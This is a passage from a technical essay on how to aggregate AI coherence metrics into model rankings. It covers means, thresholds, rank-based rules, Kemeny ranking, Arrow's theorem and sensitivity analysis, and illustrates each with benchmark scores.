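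A second dataset in the paper, with 17 benchmarks, contains a reversal. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but trails on the geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. It trails mainly because it scored 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2. Averaging over exponents also puts Claude ahead.

Averaging over exponents still requires a judgement about which range to use. Nemotron leads GLM at every exponent from −1 to 1, so Fourati's range puts Nemotron ahead even though GLM has the better worst score. Readers would learn more from seeing the means at several exponents side by side, and Fourati recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the averaged score.

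### The minimum and pass/fail thresholds

With the minimum, high scores on other metrics cannot compensate for the lowest one, so a model can raise its composite only by improving its worst metric. This makes sense when any single failure would rule out a use, but it requires a given score to mean the same thing on every metric. In the ladder data, the lowest score is strict monotonicity for 11 configurations and the trend test for the other four. Direct accuracy is never the lowest, so it does not affect the ranking, but this may only mean that direct comparisons are easier.

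Thresholds avoid this problem because the evaluator can set a different one for each metric. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches. Its reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is left out and treated as a hard constraint, because an average could hide the catastrophic harm caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

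A coherence evaluator could set thresholds in the same way for rare but expensive failures, such as accepting a series of trades that empties an account. Thresholds also suit metrics for which a higher score is not always better, such as the trend test.

The level of the threshold can decide the winner, however. Suppose the evaluator requires a minimum score on the trend test and then ranks the remaining models by strict monotonicity:

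- With a threshold of 58% or lower, Opus 4.6 with reasoning comes first.
- With a threshold between 58% and 79.1%, GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning comes first.
- With a threshold between 79.1% and 89.6%, Nemotron-3 Super without reasoning comes first.

A model just below the threshold gets the same result as one far below it. The evaluator should therefore set the threshold before seeing the scores and base it on something other than the models being compared, such as the loss a user could tolerate.

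### Mean rank and pairwise majority

Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna advise against averaging indicators that are too weakly correlated, and give 0.4 to 0.8 as the suitable range. Strict monotonicity and the trend test are negatively correlated, so they fall outside this range. Rules based on order don't require correlated metrics or a common scale, but they may not produce a clear winner when metrics disagree this much.

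Mean rank is the average of a model's positions across the metrics. The Borda count and mean win rate, two other common rules, give the same order when there are no ties. The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each metric. Mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats, averaged across the metrics. If a model's mean rank among n models is r, its mean win rate is (n − r)/(n − 1).

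Pairwise majority compares two models at a time, and model A beats model B if more metrics favour A than favour B. The table gives each model's position on each metric in brackets.

| Configuration | Direct accuracy | Strict monotonicity | Significant rising trend | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 98.6 (3) | 79.5 (1) | 79.1 (2) | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 99.2 (1) | 74.3 (2) | 70.0 (3) | 2 |
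| Mistral Small, reasoning on | 98.9 (2) | 59.8 (3) | 84.0 (1) | 2 |

GLM beats GPT-5.4 Mini on strict monotonicity and the trend test. Mini beats Mistral on accuracy and strict monotonicity. Mistral beats GLM on accuracy and the trend test. Pairwise majority therefore produces a cycle, the same fault that a transitivity metric is meant to detect in a model's choices. Mean rank also leaves the three models tied, because each ranks first, second and third once.

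Adding a fourth configuration breaks the tie on mean rank, and the winner depends on which one the evaluator adds.

| Added configuration | GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | Mistral Small, reasoning on | Added configuration's own mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning on | **2.00** | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 2.33 | 2.33 | **2.00** | 3.33 |

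The added configuration comes last in both cases. When it is GLM with reasoning, it scores above Mistral on strict monotonicity (70.7) and above Mini on the trend test (75.8), so Mistral and Mini each lose a place. GLM without reasoning loses none and wins. When the added configuration is GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning, it scores 82.3 on the trend test, above both GLM and the reasoning version of Mini. Those two each lose a place, so Mistral wins.

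Pairwise majority is unaffected by such additions, because the result between two models depends only on their own scores. The cycle remains.

The cycle and the tie both depend on accuracy differences of only 0.3 points from one model to the next. With about 4,200 direct comparisons per configuration, that is roughly 13 answers, which may be too few to tell the models apart. If the evaluator treats the three accuracy scores as equal, GLM beats Mini and the other two pairs tie, so the cycle disappears. GLM then also has the best mean rank. The arithmetic mean also puts GLM clearly ahead, at 85.7 compared with 81.2 for Mini and 80.9 for Mistral. The rules based on order don't reflect the size of GLM's lead because they count a 0.3-point lead on accuracy as much as a 19.7-point lead on strict monotonicity.

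Cycles can also involve many more models. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Arrow* using as a shortlist the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Here the shortlist contains all 15 configurations, so pairwise majority cannot exclude even GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which has the lowest arithmetic mean. Nano belongs to a cycle in which each model beats the next and the last beats the first: GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, Ministral 3B, GPT-5.4 without reasoning, Opus with reasoning, Nemotron without reasoning, Mistral Small, and GLM without reasoning.

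### When the order-based rules are useful

Mean rank is useful when the evaluator trusts how each metric orders the models but not the distances between scores, and has fixed in advance which models to compare. Earlier versions of HELM, Stanford's series of language model leaderboards, used a similar rank-based measure, mean win rate. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaces it with the mean score because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and small changes in scores can reverse ranks.

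However, mean win rate can be harder to manipulate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many test sets a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under pairwise majority. This could matter for coherence if developers start training models on published coherence tests. But with only three or four metrics, a developer would need to train on only a few tests under any rule.

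Pairwise majority is simplest with two models and an odd number of metrics, because a cycle is then impossible and a tie can occur only if the models have equal scores on some metric. With more models, the evaluator can check for cycles before using this rule. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based only on order can avoid every such problem for all possible sets of rankings.

### The Kemeny ranking

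The Kemeny ranking is the order of the models that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons on the individual metrics. To find it, the evaluator counts the contradictions in each possible order. At least one such ranking always exists, even when the majority results form a cycle. If the majority results contain no ties or cycles, they already form this ranking.

In the example with GLM, Mini and Mistral, three metrics and three pairs give nine comparisons. Three of the possible orders each contradict four comparisons: GLM, Mini, Mistral; Mini, Mistral, GLM; and Mistral, GLM, Mini. The other three orders each contradict five. The Kemeny rule therefore produces a three-way tie, and neither of the configurations added above would break it.

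The evaluator can break the tie by weighting the metrics unequally, so that each contradiction counts by the weight of its metric. But a small change in the weights can then change which model comes first. If every metric has less than half the weight, the combined ranking in this example is the same as the ranking on the metric with the most weight. With 34% on strict monotonicity and 33% on each of the others, GLM comes first. Moving one percentage point from strict monotonicity to accuracy puts Mini first, and moving it to the trend test puts Mistral first. In a weighted average of the scores, such a small change would leave GLM well ahead.

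The Kemeny ranking also takes more computation to find as the number of models grows. Three models have six possible orders, but 15 have about 1.3 trillion, so software has to find the ranking without checking every order. For coherence metrics, the Kemeny ranking is most useful when there are few models, the scales are not comparable and the evaluator needs a complete order.

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban et al., 2025) used the Kemeny method to rank 15 models that extract information from medical reports. Mistral Small came first, but Llama 4 Maverick had a higher average score (0.81 versus 0.80). The paper reports both results and concludes that no model had a significant advantage, because the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially.

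## What Arrow's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy five conditions that each look reasonable. Arrow had in mind voters ranking candidates, but the proof also applies to coherence metrics ranking AI models. The theorem explains why both common order-based rules had a fault in the ladder data. Pairwise majority produced a cycle, and the winner under mean rank depended on which fourth model the evaluator added.

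### The five conditions

The table translates the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) into metrics and models.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings | Using pairwise majority only when there is no cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority |
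| Weak Pareto | If every metric ranks A above B, so does the result | Listing the models alphabetically |
| Non-dictatorship | No metric always decides the order of two models whenever it ranks them differently | Ranking by transitivity alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B | Mean rank |

With at least three models and a finite number of metrics, no rule meets all five conditions.

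Weak Pareto is a weaker condition than respecting dominance, because it applies only when one model beats another on every metric. Ministral 3 8B dominates Qwen 3 14B in Buchanan and Foster's data, but the two tie on three of the six metrics, so weak Pareto doesn't require a rule to put Ministral ahead. Non-dictatorship rules out ranking by transitivity even if the evaluator uses order agreement to break ties, because transitivity still decides the order of any two models that differ on it.

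Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns how an evaluator ranks models, whereas Buchanan and Foster's metric of the same name concerns how a model chooses between investments. Mean rank violates Arrow's condition even when the set of models stays the same. Suppose two metrics rank three models A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. A has a mean rank of 1.33 and B has 1.67, so A leads. If the third metric instead ranks them B, C, A, then A and B tie at 1.67, even though every metric still orders A and B as before and only C's position relative to them has changed.

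### How the proof works

A set of metrics is decisive if, whenever every metric in it ranks one model above another, the combined ranking does too, regardless of the other metrics. Under pairwise majority with three metrics, any two of them are decisive. The proof starts with the set of all metrics and shrinks the decisive set until it contains only one metric. *Elegant proof of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, course slides that follow the economist Amartya Sen, divides the argument into three steps.

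**From one pair to every pair.** Suppose the combined ranking puts model A above model B whenever every metric in a set G ranks A above B and all the other metrics rank B above A. Consider a table in which the metrics in G rank A above B and B above C, while the others rank B above both A and C. The combined ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C by weak Pareto, so it must put A above C, because rankings are transitive. The metrics outside G could have ordered A and C either way, and by independence the combined order of A and C depends only on how each metric orders those two. The combined ranking therefore puts A above C in every table where all the metrics in G do. The same reasoning, applied to other models, extends this result to every pair.

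**From a larger set to a smaller one.** The ladder data contain exactly the pattern this step needs:

- Strict monotonicity ranks GLM-4.5 Hybrid first, GPT-5.4 Mini second and Mistral Small third.
- Direct accuracy ranks Mini first, Mistral second and GLM third.
- The trend test ranks Mistral first, GLM second and Mini third.

Suppose strict monotonicity and accuracy are decisive together. Both rank Mini above Mistral, so the result does too. If the result also ranks GLM above Mistral, it agrees with strict monotonicity against the other two metrics. If it doesn't, Mini is above Mistral and Mistral is at least level with GLM, so Mini is above GLM, and the result agrees with accuracy against the other two. In either case, one metric alone has determined the result on one pair. By the argument for extending one pair to every pair, that metric is decisive on every pair. The same reasoning applies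 to any decisive set of two or more metrics, since an evaluator can split the set into two parts and give one part strict monotonicity's ranking and the other accuracy's.

Weak Pareto makes the set of all metrics decisive. Because this set is finite, repeatedly narrowing it to a smaller decisive set ends with a single decisive metric, which is a dictator.

This conclusion does not apply to pairwise majority, which can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it does for these three models. Mean rank always produces a ranking, but it does not satisfy independence, so we cannot apply a result from one table to another as the proof requires.

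If the combined results don't have to form a ranking, they can form a cycle, and the winner then depends on the order of the comparisons. If an evaluator first compares GLM with Mini and then compares the winner with Mistral, Mistral wins. If the evaluator starts with Mini and Mistral, GLM wins. A milder relaxation allows ties that are not transitive, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that the only additional rules this allows give each metric in some group a veto. If the group includes all the metrics, a model ranks ahead of another only when it is better on every metric. In the summary-judging data of Liu and colleagues, one model dominated the other in only 17 of 45 pairs, so such a rule would declare at least 28 ties.

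### What the theorem does not show

Arrow's theorem applies to a rule that an evaluator fixes before seeing the results and that has to work for every possible set of results. It does not make any particular table of scores impossible to rank. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three models, so three metrics can produce 13³ = 2,197 different tables of rankings. Without ties there are 216, and pairwise majority gives a cycle in only 12 of them. A rule violates a condition if it fails on even one table, and the theorem does not establish how often an evaluator will meet such a table.

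A metric can also agree with the final ranking in a single table without being a dictator. The arithmetic mean ranks GLM, Mini and Mistral in the same order as strict monotonicity does. With other scores, the mean could have matched the ranking by accuracy instead, so strict monotonicity does not dictate the result.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to criteria at all. She argued that a voter can change their mind, but a moral criterion gives only one ranking of the same alternatives, so there is no reason to require a rule that could handle other rankings. A coherence metric is less fixed, because new questions, another temperature setting or an updated model can all change its ranking. An evaluator who commits to a rule in advance, to avoid choosing one that favours a particular model, therefore needs it to handle rankings they haven't seen, as Arrow required.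 Hurley's objection fits better when someone only wants to summarize one finished table.

Some later theorems do apply to a single table. They replace independence with the condition that two pairs with the same pattern of wins and losses must get the same result. For example, if A beats B on transitivity and loses on every other metric, and C does the same against D, then A and B must be ranked in the same order as C and D. An evaluator can reasonably reject this condition because it forbids using the size of the gaps. The two pairs must be ranked the same way even if A leads B on transitivity by 0.1 points and C leads D by 40.

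### Changing a model's scores and adding a model

Arrow's independence condition compares two possible tables of results for the same models. People often confuse it with the demand that adding a model should leave the order of the others unchanged, which keeps the existing results and changes the list of models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the confusion comes from Arrow, who motivated the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, even though nobody's preferences change in that example.

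A rule can satisfy Arrow's independence condition without keeping existing models in the same order when new ones are added, and vice versa. Suppose an evaluator scores each model by how many of ten fixed reference models it beats on each metric. Adding new models can't reorder the old ones, but if a reference model gets a different score on a repeat test, two other models can swap places, which violates Arrow's condition. Now suppose the evaluator ranks by transitivity alone when there are fewer than ten models and by order agreement alone otherwise. Only one metric counts for any fixed list, so Arrow's independence condition holds (though non-dictatorship does not), but adding a tenth model can reverse the whole ranking.

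The min–max composite of the ladder scores fails both demands. Removing GLM-4.5 Base moved Opus 4.6 with reasoning ahead of GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning. Changing the base model's score instead of removing it can also put Opus ahead. If a repeat test had given the base model a strict monotonicity of 20% instead of 10.1%, with its other scores unchanged, Opus would have led Nano even though neither model's own test results had changed.

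Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapt the theorem to tests of AI models, with tasks as voters. Their version of independence compares different lists of models and so covers the addition of a model too. In their example, nine tasks rank three models, and an added model D changes the winner under mean win rate:

| Tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
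|---|---|---|
| Four | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Three | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| Two | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with ten wins each and C has seven. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17 for A, but its rankings give 16). The order of A, B and C stayed the same on every task. These three models also form a majority cycle, so pairwise majority would not have given a usable ranking either.

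*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) added random systems to two language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, to see how often the order of existing systems changed. The additions changed the order under two rules that award points for position. On GLUE, changing the combining rule moved the human baseline by up to 13 places.

Researchers disagree about whether independence is worth keeping. One argument against it is that other models' positions can be informative. If ten models lie between A and B on a metric, the gap between A and B is probably more meaningful than if none do, but independence forbids an evaluator from using that information. Welsch adds in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* that the condition matters little when the list of things to rank is fixed. The case for independence is stronger on a public leaderboard, where new models keep arriving.

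### When the metrics supply scores

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but coherence metrics also supply numerical scores. Sen showed that using these scores doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if each metric's zero and unit are arbitrary. In that case, the overall ranking must stay the same when an evaluator replaces every score x on a metric with ax + b, where a is positive.

GLM leads Mini on strict monotonicity by 79.5 to 74.3. With suitable values of a and b, these scores become 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, or any other pair with GLM ahead. The scores of just two models therefore carry no more information than their order. Under independence, the evaluator can use only those two models' scores to rank them, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

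A third model would help, because the ratio between two gaps is real information that doesn't depend on a metric's unit or zero. On strict monotonicity, GLM leads Mini by 5.2 points and Mini leads Mistral by 14.5, so the second gap is 2.8 times the first. But independence forbids using Mistral to decide between GLM and Mini. Min–max scaling and z-scores escape the impossibility by giving up independence. They measure every gap against the spread of all the models being compared, so an arbitrary zero or unit cancels out.

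The alternative is to fix some part of the scale by judgement or by measurement. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, studied which formulas for combining pollution measures then give the same ranking in every allowed unit. The table adapts the results that Welsch later surveyed. They apply to formulas in which each item's composite depends only on that item's own scores, changes smoothly with them, and never falls when one of them rises.

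| What is fixed | What may change | Formulas that keep the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the zeros nor the units | Each metric's zero and unit separately | A single metric |
| The metrics' units relative to one another | Each zero separately, all units together | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| The metrics' zeros and units relative to one another | All zeros together, all units together | Weighted arithmetic mean and some others, such as the minimum |
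| Every zero | Each unit separately | Weighted geometric mean |
| Every zero, and the units relative to one another | All units together | Power means and some others |

Welsch illustrates the geometric mean with Dutch pollution in 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, and phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255, which suggests an improvement. But one kiloton of phosphorus does the same damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an analyst could equally report the phosphorus as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls either way, from 253.5 to 249.0 with phosphorus units and from 801.6 to 787.4 with nitrogen units.

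Among coherence metrics, the closest parallel is money lost to a trader. Zero loss has a clear meaning, but the amount can be measured in dollars or euros, per trade or per thousand trades. A geometric mean of several such losses ranks the models the same way whatever the units, as long as no loss is exactly zero.

Most coherence metrics are shares of consistent answers, which have a natural zero and unit, so the table would allow any of these formulas. But a natural unit only prevents a change of unit from altering the ranking, and doesn't establish that ten points of transitivity matter as much as ten points of order agreement. The natural zero is also debatable, because an evaluator could set zero at a random chooser's score or count violations instead. That choice can reverse a ranking by geometric mean, as it did with the invented models P and Q.

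Combining measures with different kinds of scale is harder. The hidden trait in a latent-trait model, such as the capability that Ho and colleagues estimated, has an arbitrary zero and unit, while monetary loss has a fixed zero. Welsch reports that when two such measures are combined, changes of scale can alter the ranking unless it uses only one of them. The same problem affects water quality indices that combine temperature with pollutant loads.

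#### Grades

Grading models avoids Arrow's impossibility result without requiring a numerical scale. An evaluator grades each model as high, medium or low on each metric, using boundaries fixed in advance, and ranks the models by their median grade. With an odd number of metrics, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when they are restated in terms of grades instead of rankings. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover grading.

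This escape from Arrow's theorem depends on a grade meaning the same thing on every metric, which is again a judgement. Suppose 98% accuracy is high, and on strict monotonicity and the trend test, scores below 65% are low, scores of at least 75% are high, and those in between are medium. GLM and Mistral then tie with a middle grade of high, while Mini's is medium. If a high grade on those two metrics requires 80% instead, GLM's middle grade drops to medium and Mistral wins alone.

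### Diversity and stability in benchmarks

Arrow's theorem says nothing about how unstable a real ranking is. Zhang and Hardt measured this for seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use mean win rate, and compared it with how much the tasks in each benchmark disagree. They define disagreement, which they call diversity, as

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number of models, and S is the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. Diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and 1 when all the models have the same total.

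They measured sensitivity by how far an irrelevant change can move the ranking. For benchmarks based on mean win rate, they ranked the top 20% of models alone, then added whichever of the remaining models disturbed that ranking most. For benchmarks based on averages, they calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on that task towards chance, so the gaps between models shrink in proportion.

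The effect on the average is the same as giving that task less weight. The sensitivity of these benchmarks therefore also measures how far reweighting can move a ranking. In the main results, one task can have at least 100 times the weight of another.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap | Largest move, as a share of the possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
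| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Among the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped and at 0.77 with the largest move. Among those based on mean win rate, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding models could move some model at least half of the possible distance. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark gains diversity only by losing stability.

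Part of this trade-off follows from dominance, because the more the tasks disagree, the fewer pairs of models are safe from a change of weights. The plots also include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, and such extremes tend to strengthen a correlation. The sensitivities are close to worst cases because the researchers searched for the most disruptive change. A milder test, in which no task could have more than twice the weight of another, is more relevant to an evaluator choosing between sensible weights. In that test, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM still swapped, and one model moved 45% of the possible distance.

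Diversity also depends on the number of tasks. For n unrelated rankings, it averages 1 − 1/n, or about 0.83 for six. OpenLLM has six tasks and a diversity of 0.82, so the tasks' rankings of the 100 top models in the study were nearly unrelated, and averaging them could reveal little common ranking.

### When pairwise majority works

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues study which patterns of rankings avoid Arrow's impossibility result. They treat metrics as the voters, as in a coherence composite, and take their main data from HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

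Cycles and reversals are both common. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Cycles like this occur in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of some of those 15 under mean rank. In world history, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not.

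Cycles exist in most subjects, but the figure of 51 does not show that a typical comparison contains one, because a subject counted if it had even one cycle. The search covered every choice of three metrics from six and every three models with complete results. With 22 models, that is about 30,800 combinations per subject.

The paper then gives three conditions under which pairwise majority produces a ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, apart from unrestricted domain.

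Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are, in either direction, from the point it ranks highest. In questions on human aging, for example, accuracy ranks a later version of GPT-4 first, brevity an earlier version and speed GPT-3.5. If the models are placed in that order, no metric ranks the middle one last, so the earlier GPT-4 beats each of the others by two metrics to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons between pairs of models always give a ranking when the metrics' rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd.

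Rankings are **group-separable** when the evaluator can split any group of three or more models into two parts so that every metric ranks all of one part above all of the other. The metrics may disagree about which part is better. For example, accuracy might rank all the large models above all the small ones, while speed does the reverse. This condition also needs an odd number of metrics.

If no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models, then all the disagreement must concern the same two neighbours in the ranking, so no cycle can form.

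With only three models, the first two conditions are easy to check. The rankings are single-peaked if some model is never last, and group-separable if some model is never in the middle. GLM, Mini and Mistral meet neither condition, since each is last once and in the middle once. With an even number of metrics, ties can make the combined ranking inconsistent. If one metric ranks three models C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet C beats A on both metrics. One remedy is to count a fixed ranking, chosen in advance to fit the same line, as an extra vote.

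Gordienko and colleagues tested these conditions on 83 sets of models and 42 combinations of three to six metrics, which gave 198,702 sets of rankings across the subjects. Majority produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The result depended heavily on which metrics they combined:

| Three metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority gives a ranking |
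|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% is less reassuring than it looks. The accuracy metrics differ mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer, so two of them nearly always agree and outvote the efficiency metric. If they agreed every time, there would be no cycles, but only because the efficiency metric would have no influence. The majority ranking would always match theirs, making each accuracy metric a dictator in Arrow's sense. Four of the six metrics in the main test measure accuracy, which also raises the overall figure of 93.65%.

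Majority rule produces a consistent ranking less often as more models are compared. With three metrics, it did so for 98.3% of the sets of three models, 94.0% of the sets of five and 80.0% of the sets of nine. With four metrics and nine models, the figure was 58.5%. The method of breaking ties also affects how often rankings are single-peaked. When the researchers broke ties alphabetically, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations of models and metrics, compared with about 30% when they broke ties at random. Coherence scores that bunch near 100% would produce many ties.

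The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so majority can work without them. In two other collections of tests, which compare older kinds of machine-learning model, it often did:

| Collection | Metrics | At least one condition holds | Majority gives a ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB, 63 datasets | Accuracy and two kinds of robustness | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML, 80 datasets | Accuracy, training time and test time | 4 | 40 | 61 |

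### Whether coherence metrics align or conflict

Coherence metrics could resemble either case. They all concern consistency, and noisy answers can lower several of them at once. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, transitivity rose with self-agreement. This resembles PMLB, where the metrics measure different aspects of reliable performance. But negation agreement was almost unrelated to transitivity and order agreement in Liu and colleagues' tests, and strict monotonicity and the trend test move in opposite directions in the ladder data.

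The ladder scores can show how much depends on the choice of metrics. The 15 configurations with complete scores form 455 groups of three, and the table counts how many have a majority cycle.

| Metrics | Diversity | Groups with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct accuracy, strict monotonicity and trend test | 0.85 | 42 (9.2%) |
| Direct accuracy, strict monotonicity and isotonic R² | 0.48 | 3 (0.7%) |
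| Three unrelated rankings, on average | 0.67 | 5.6% |

With the trend test, cycles are more common than expected by chance. Replacing it with isotonic R² removes nearly all of them, and GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning then beats each of the other 14 configurations. For comparison, 1.7% of groups of three models in the HELM data had a cycle with three metrics.

The replacement does not prove that coherence metrics naturally agree. Strict monotonicity and isotonic R² are computed from the same curves, so together they may outweigh accuracy, as two accuracy metrics outweighed efficiency. The trend test may not belong in a coherence score.

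Neither Gordienko and colleagues nor Zhang and Hardt tested coherence metrics. The ladder data cover one requirement, measured in several ways, and give one overall table. A proper test would measure transitivity, invariance, stability and exploitability on the same models across many sets of questions, then count the sets in which majority rule gives a ranking. The answer may vary with the task, as dominance between models did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

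## Testing whether a ranking survives other reasonable choices

Once the scores exist, an evaluator can easily check whether a ranking depends on how the metrics were combined, because recomputing a composite takes seconds. The check has six steps.

1. Look for dominance, which no positive weights can overturn.
2. Before computing any composite, list the defensible metrics, scales, weights and aggregation rules, with a reason for each.
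3. Recompute the ranking for every combination that works. Some don't, such as a geometric mean of z-scores.
4. Resample the questions and recompute.
5. Reword the prompts, collect new answers and recompute.
6. For every pair of models, record how often each one leads and which choices change the order.

Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, which form 120 pairs. When the metrics are strict monotonicity, isotonic R² and the trend test, one configuration dominates the other in 26 pairs. Without the trend test, whose place in a composite is doubtful, the number rises to 81. In the 55 pairs that make up the difference, changing the weights can reverse the order only if the composite includes the trend test.

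### One pair under six rules

Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 80.1% on strict monotonicity, 0.955 on R² and 58.0% on the trend test. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning scored 54.1%, 0.932 and 82.3%, so Opus is ahead on the first two metrics and behind on the third. The table combines the three scores using six rules, with equal weights and with R² multiplied by 100 where a rule needs a common scale.

| Rule | Opus 4.6, reasoning on | GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | Leader |
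|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 77.9 | 76.5 | Opus |
| Geometric mean | 76.3 | 74.6 | Opus |
| Minimum | 58.0 | 54.1 | Opus |
| Mean rank among the 16 (lower is better) | 7.8 | 9.3 | Opus |
| Pairwise majority | 2 metrics | 1 metric | Opus |
| Min–max mean | 0.637 | 0.701 | Mini |

On the raw scores, Opus's two leads total 28.3 points and its deficit on the trend test is 24.3. After min–max scaling, the leads total 0.58 and the deficit is 0.77, because scores on the trend test span less than half the range of scores on strict monotonicity.

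Opus leads under five of the six rules, but that fraction depends on which rules are on the list. Adding the harmonic mean, which Opus wins by 74.6 to 72.5, makes it six out of seven. Adding z-scores instead, which favour Mini, makes it five out of seven. The choice of metrics matters too. Pairwise majority becomes a tie if the evaluator includes accuracy in direct comparisons as a fourth metric (98.2% for Opus and 98.4% for Mini). Five in six is therefore not the probability that Opus is more coherent. That reading would make sense if the evaluator had drawn the rules at random from a population of correct ones, or had good grounds for believing equally in each.

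The five results for Opus are also not independent evidence. The raw mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all start from the same raw percentages, so they all assume that a point on one metric is comparable to a point on another. Anyone who rejects that assumption has a reason to discount all three.

### Varying several choices at once

People who build composite indicators have developed a more systematic version of this check. The OECD handbook divides it into uncertainty analysis, which measures how far the scores and ranks move when the choices change, and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choices that move them. The handbook recommends varying the included indicators, the scales, the weights and the aggregation rule, and allowing for errors in the data.

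*Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the guide to a software package for composite indicators, warns against changing only one choice at a time, because choices interact. The next table gives an example with Opus and Mini. It uses only the arithmetic mean and varies three choices: whether to include the trend test, whether to use raw or min–max scores, and whether to count strict monotonicity once or twice. Each cell gives Opus's score and then Mini's.

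| Metrics | Raw, counted once | Raw, counted twice | Min–max, counted once | Min–max, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trend test | 77.9, 76.5 | 78.4, 70.9 | **0.637, 0.701** | 0.728, 0.683 |
| Without the trend test | 87.8, 73.7 | 85.2, 67.1 | 0.955, 0.667 | 0.970, 0.654 |

Mini leads in only one of the eight cells. Suppose an evaluator starts without the trend test, uses raw scores and counts strict monotonicity twice. Opus stays ahead if the evaluator changes any one or two of these choices, so the evaluator will find the reversal only by changing all three.

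A sensitivity index puts a number on this. For a choice x and a result y, the index is

S = V[E(y | x)] / V(y),

where V is the variance and E(y | x) is the average result for each option of that choice. Let y be 1 when Opus leads and 0 when Mini does. Opus leads in seven cells out of eight, so V(y) is 7/8 × 1/8, or 7/64. With the trend test, Opus leads in three cells out of four, and without it in all four. The variance of those two averages is 1/64, so the index for including the trend test is 1/7. The scale and the weight also have an index of 1/7 each. The remaining 4/7 comes from interactions, which a check of one choice at a time could miss.

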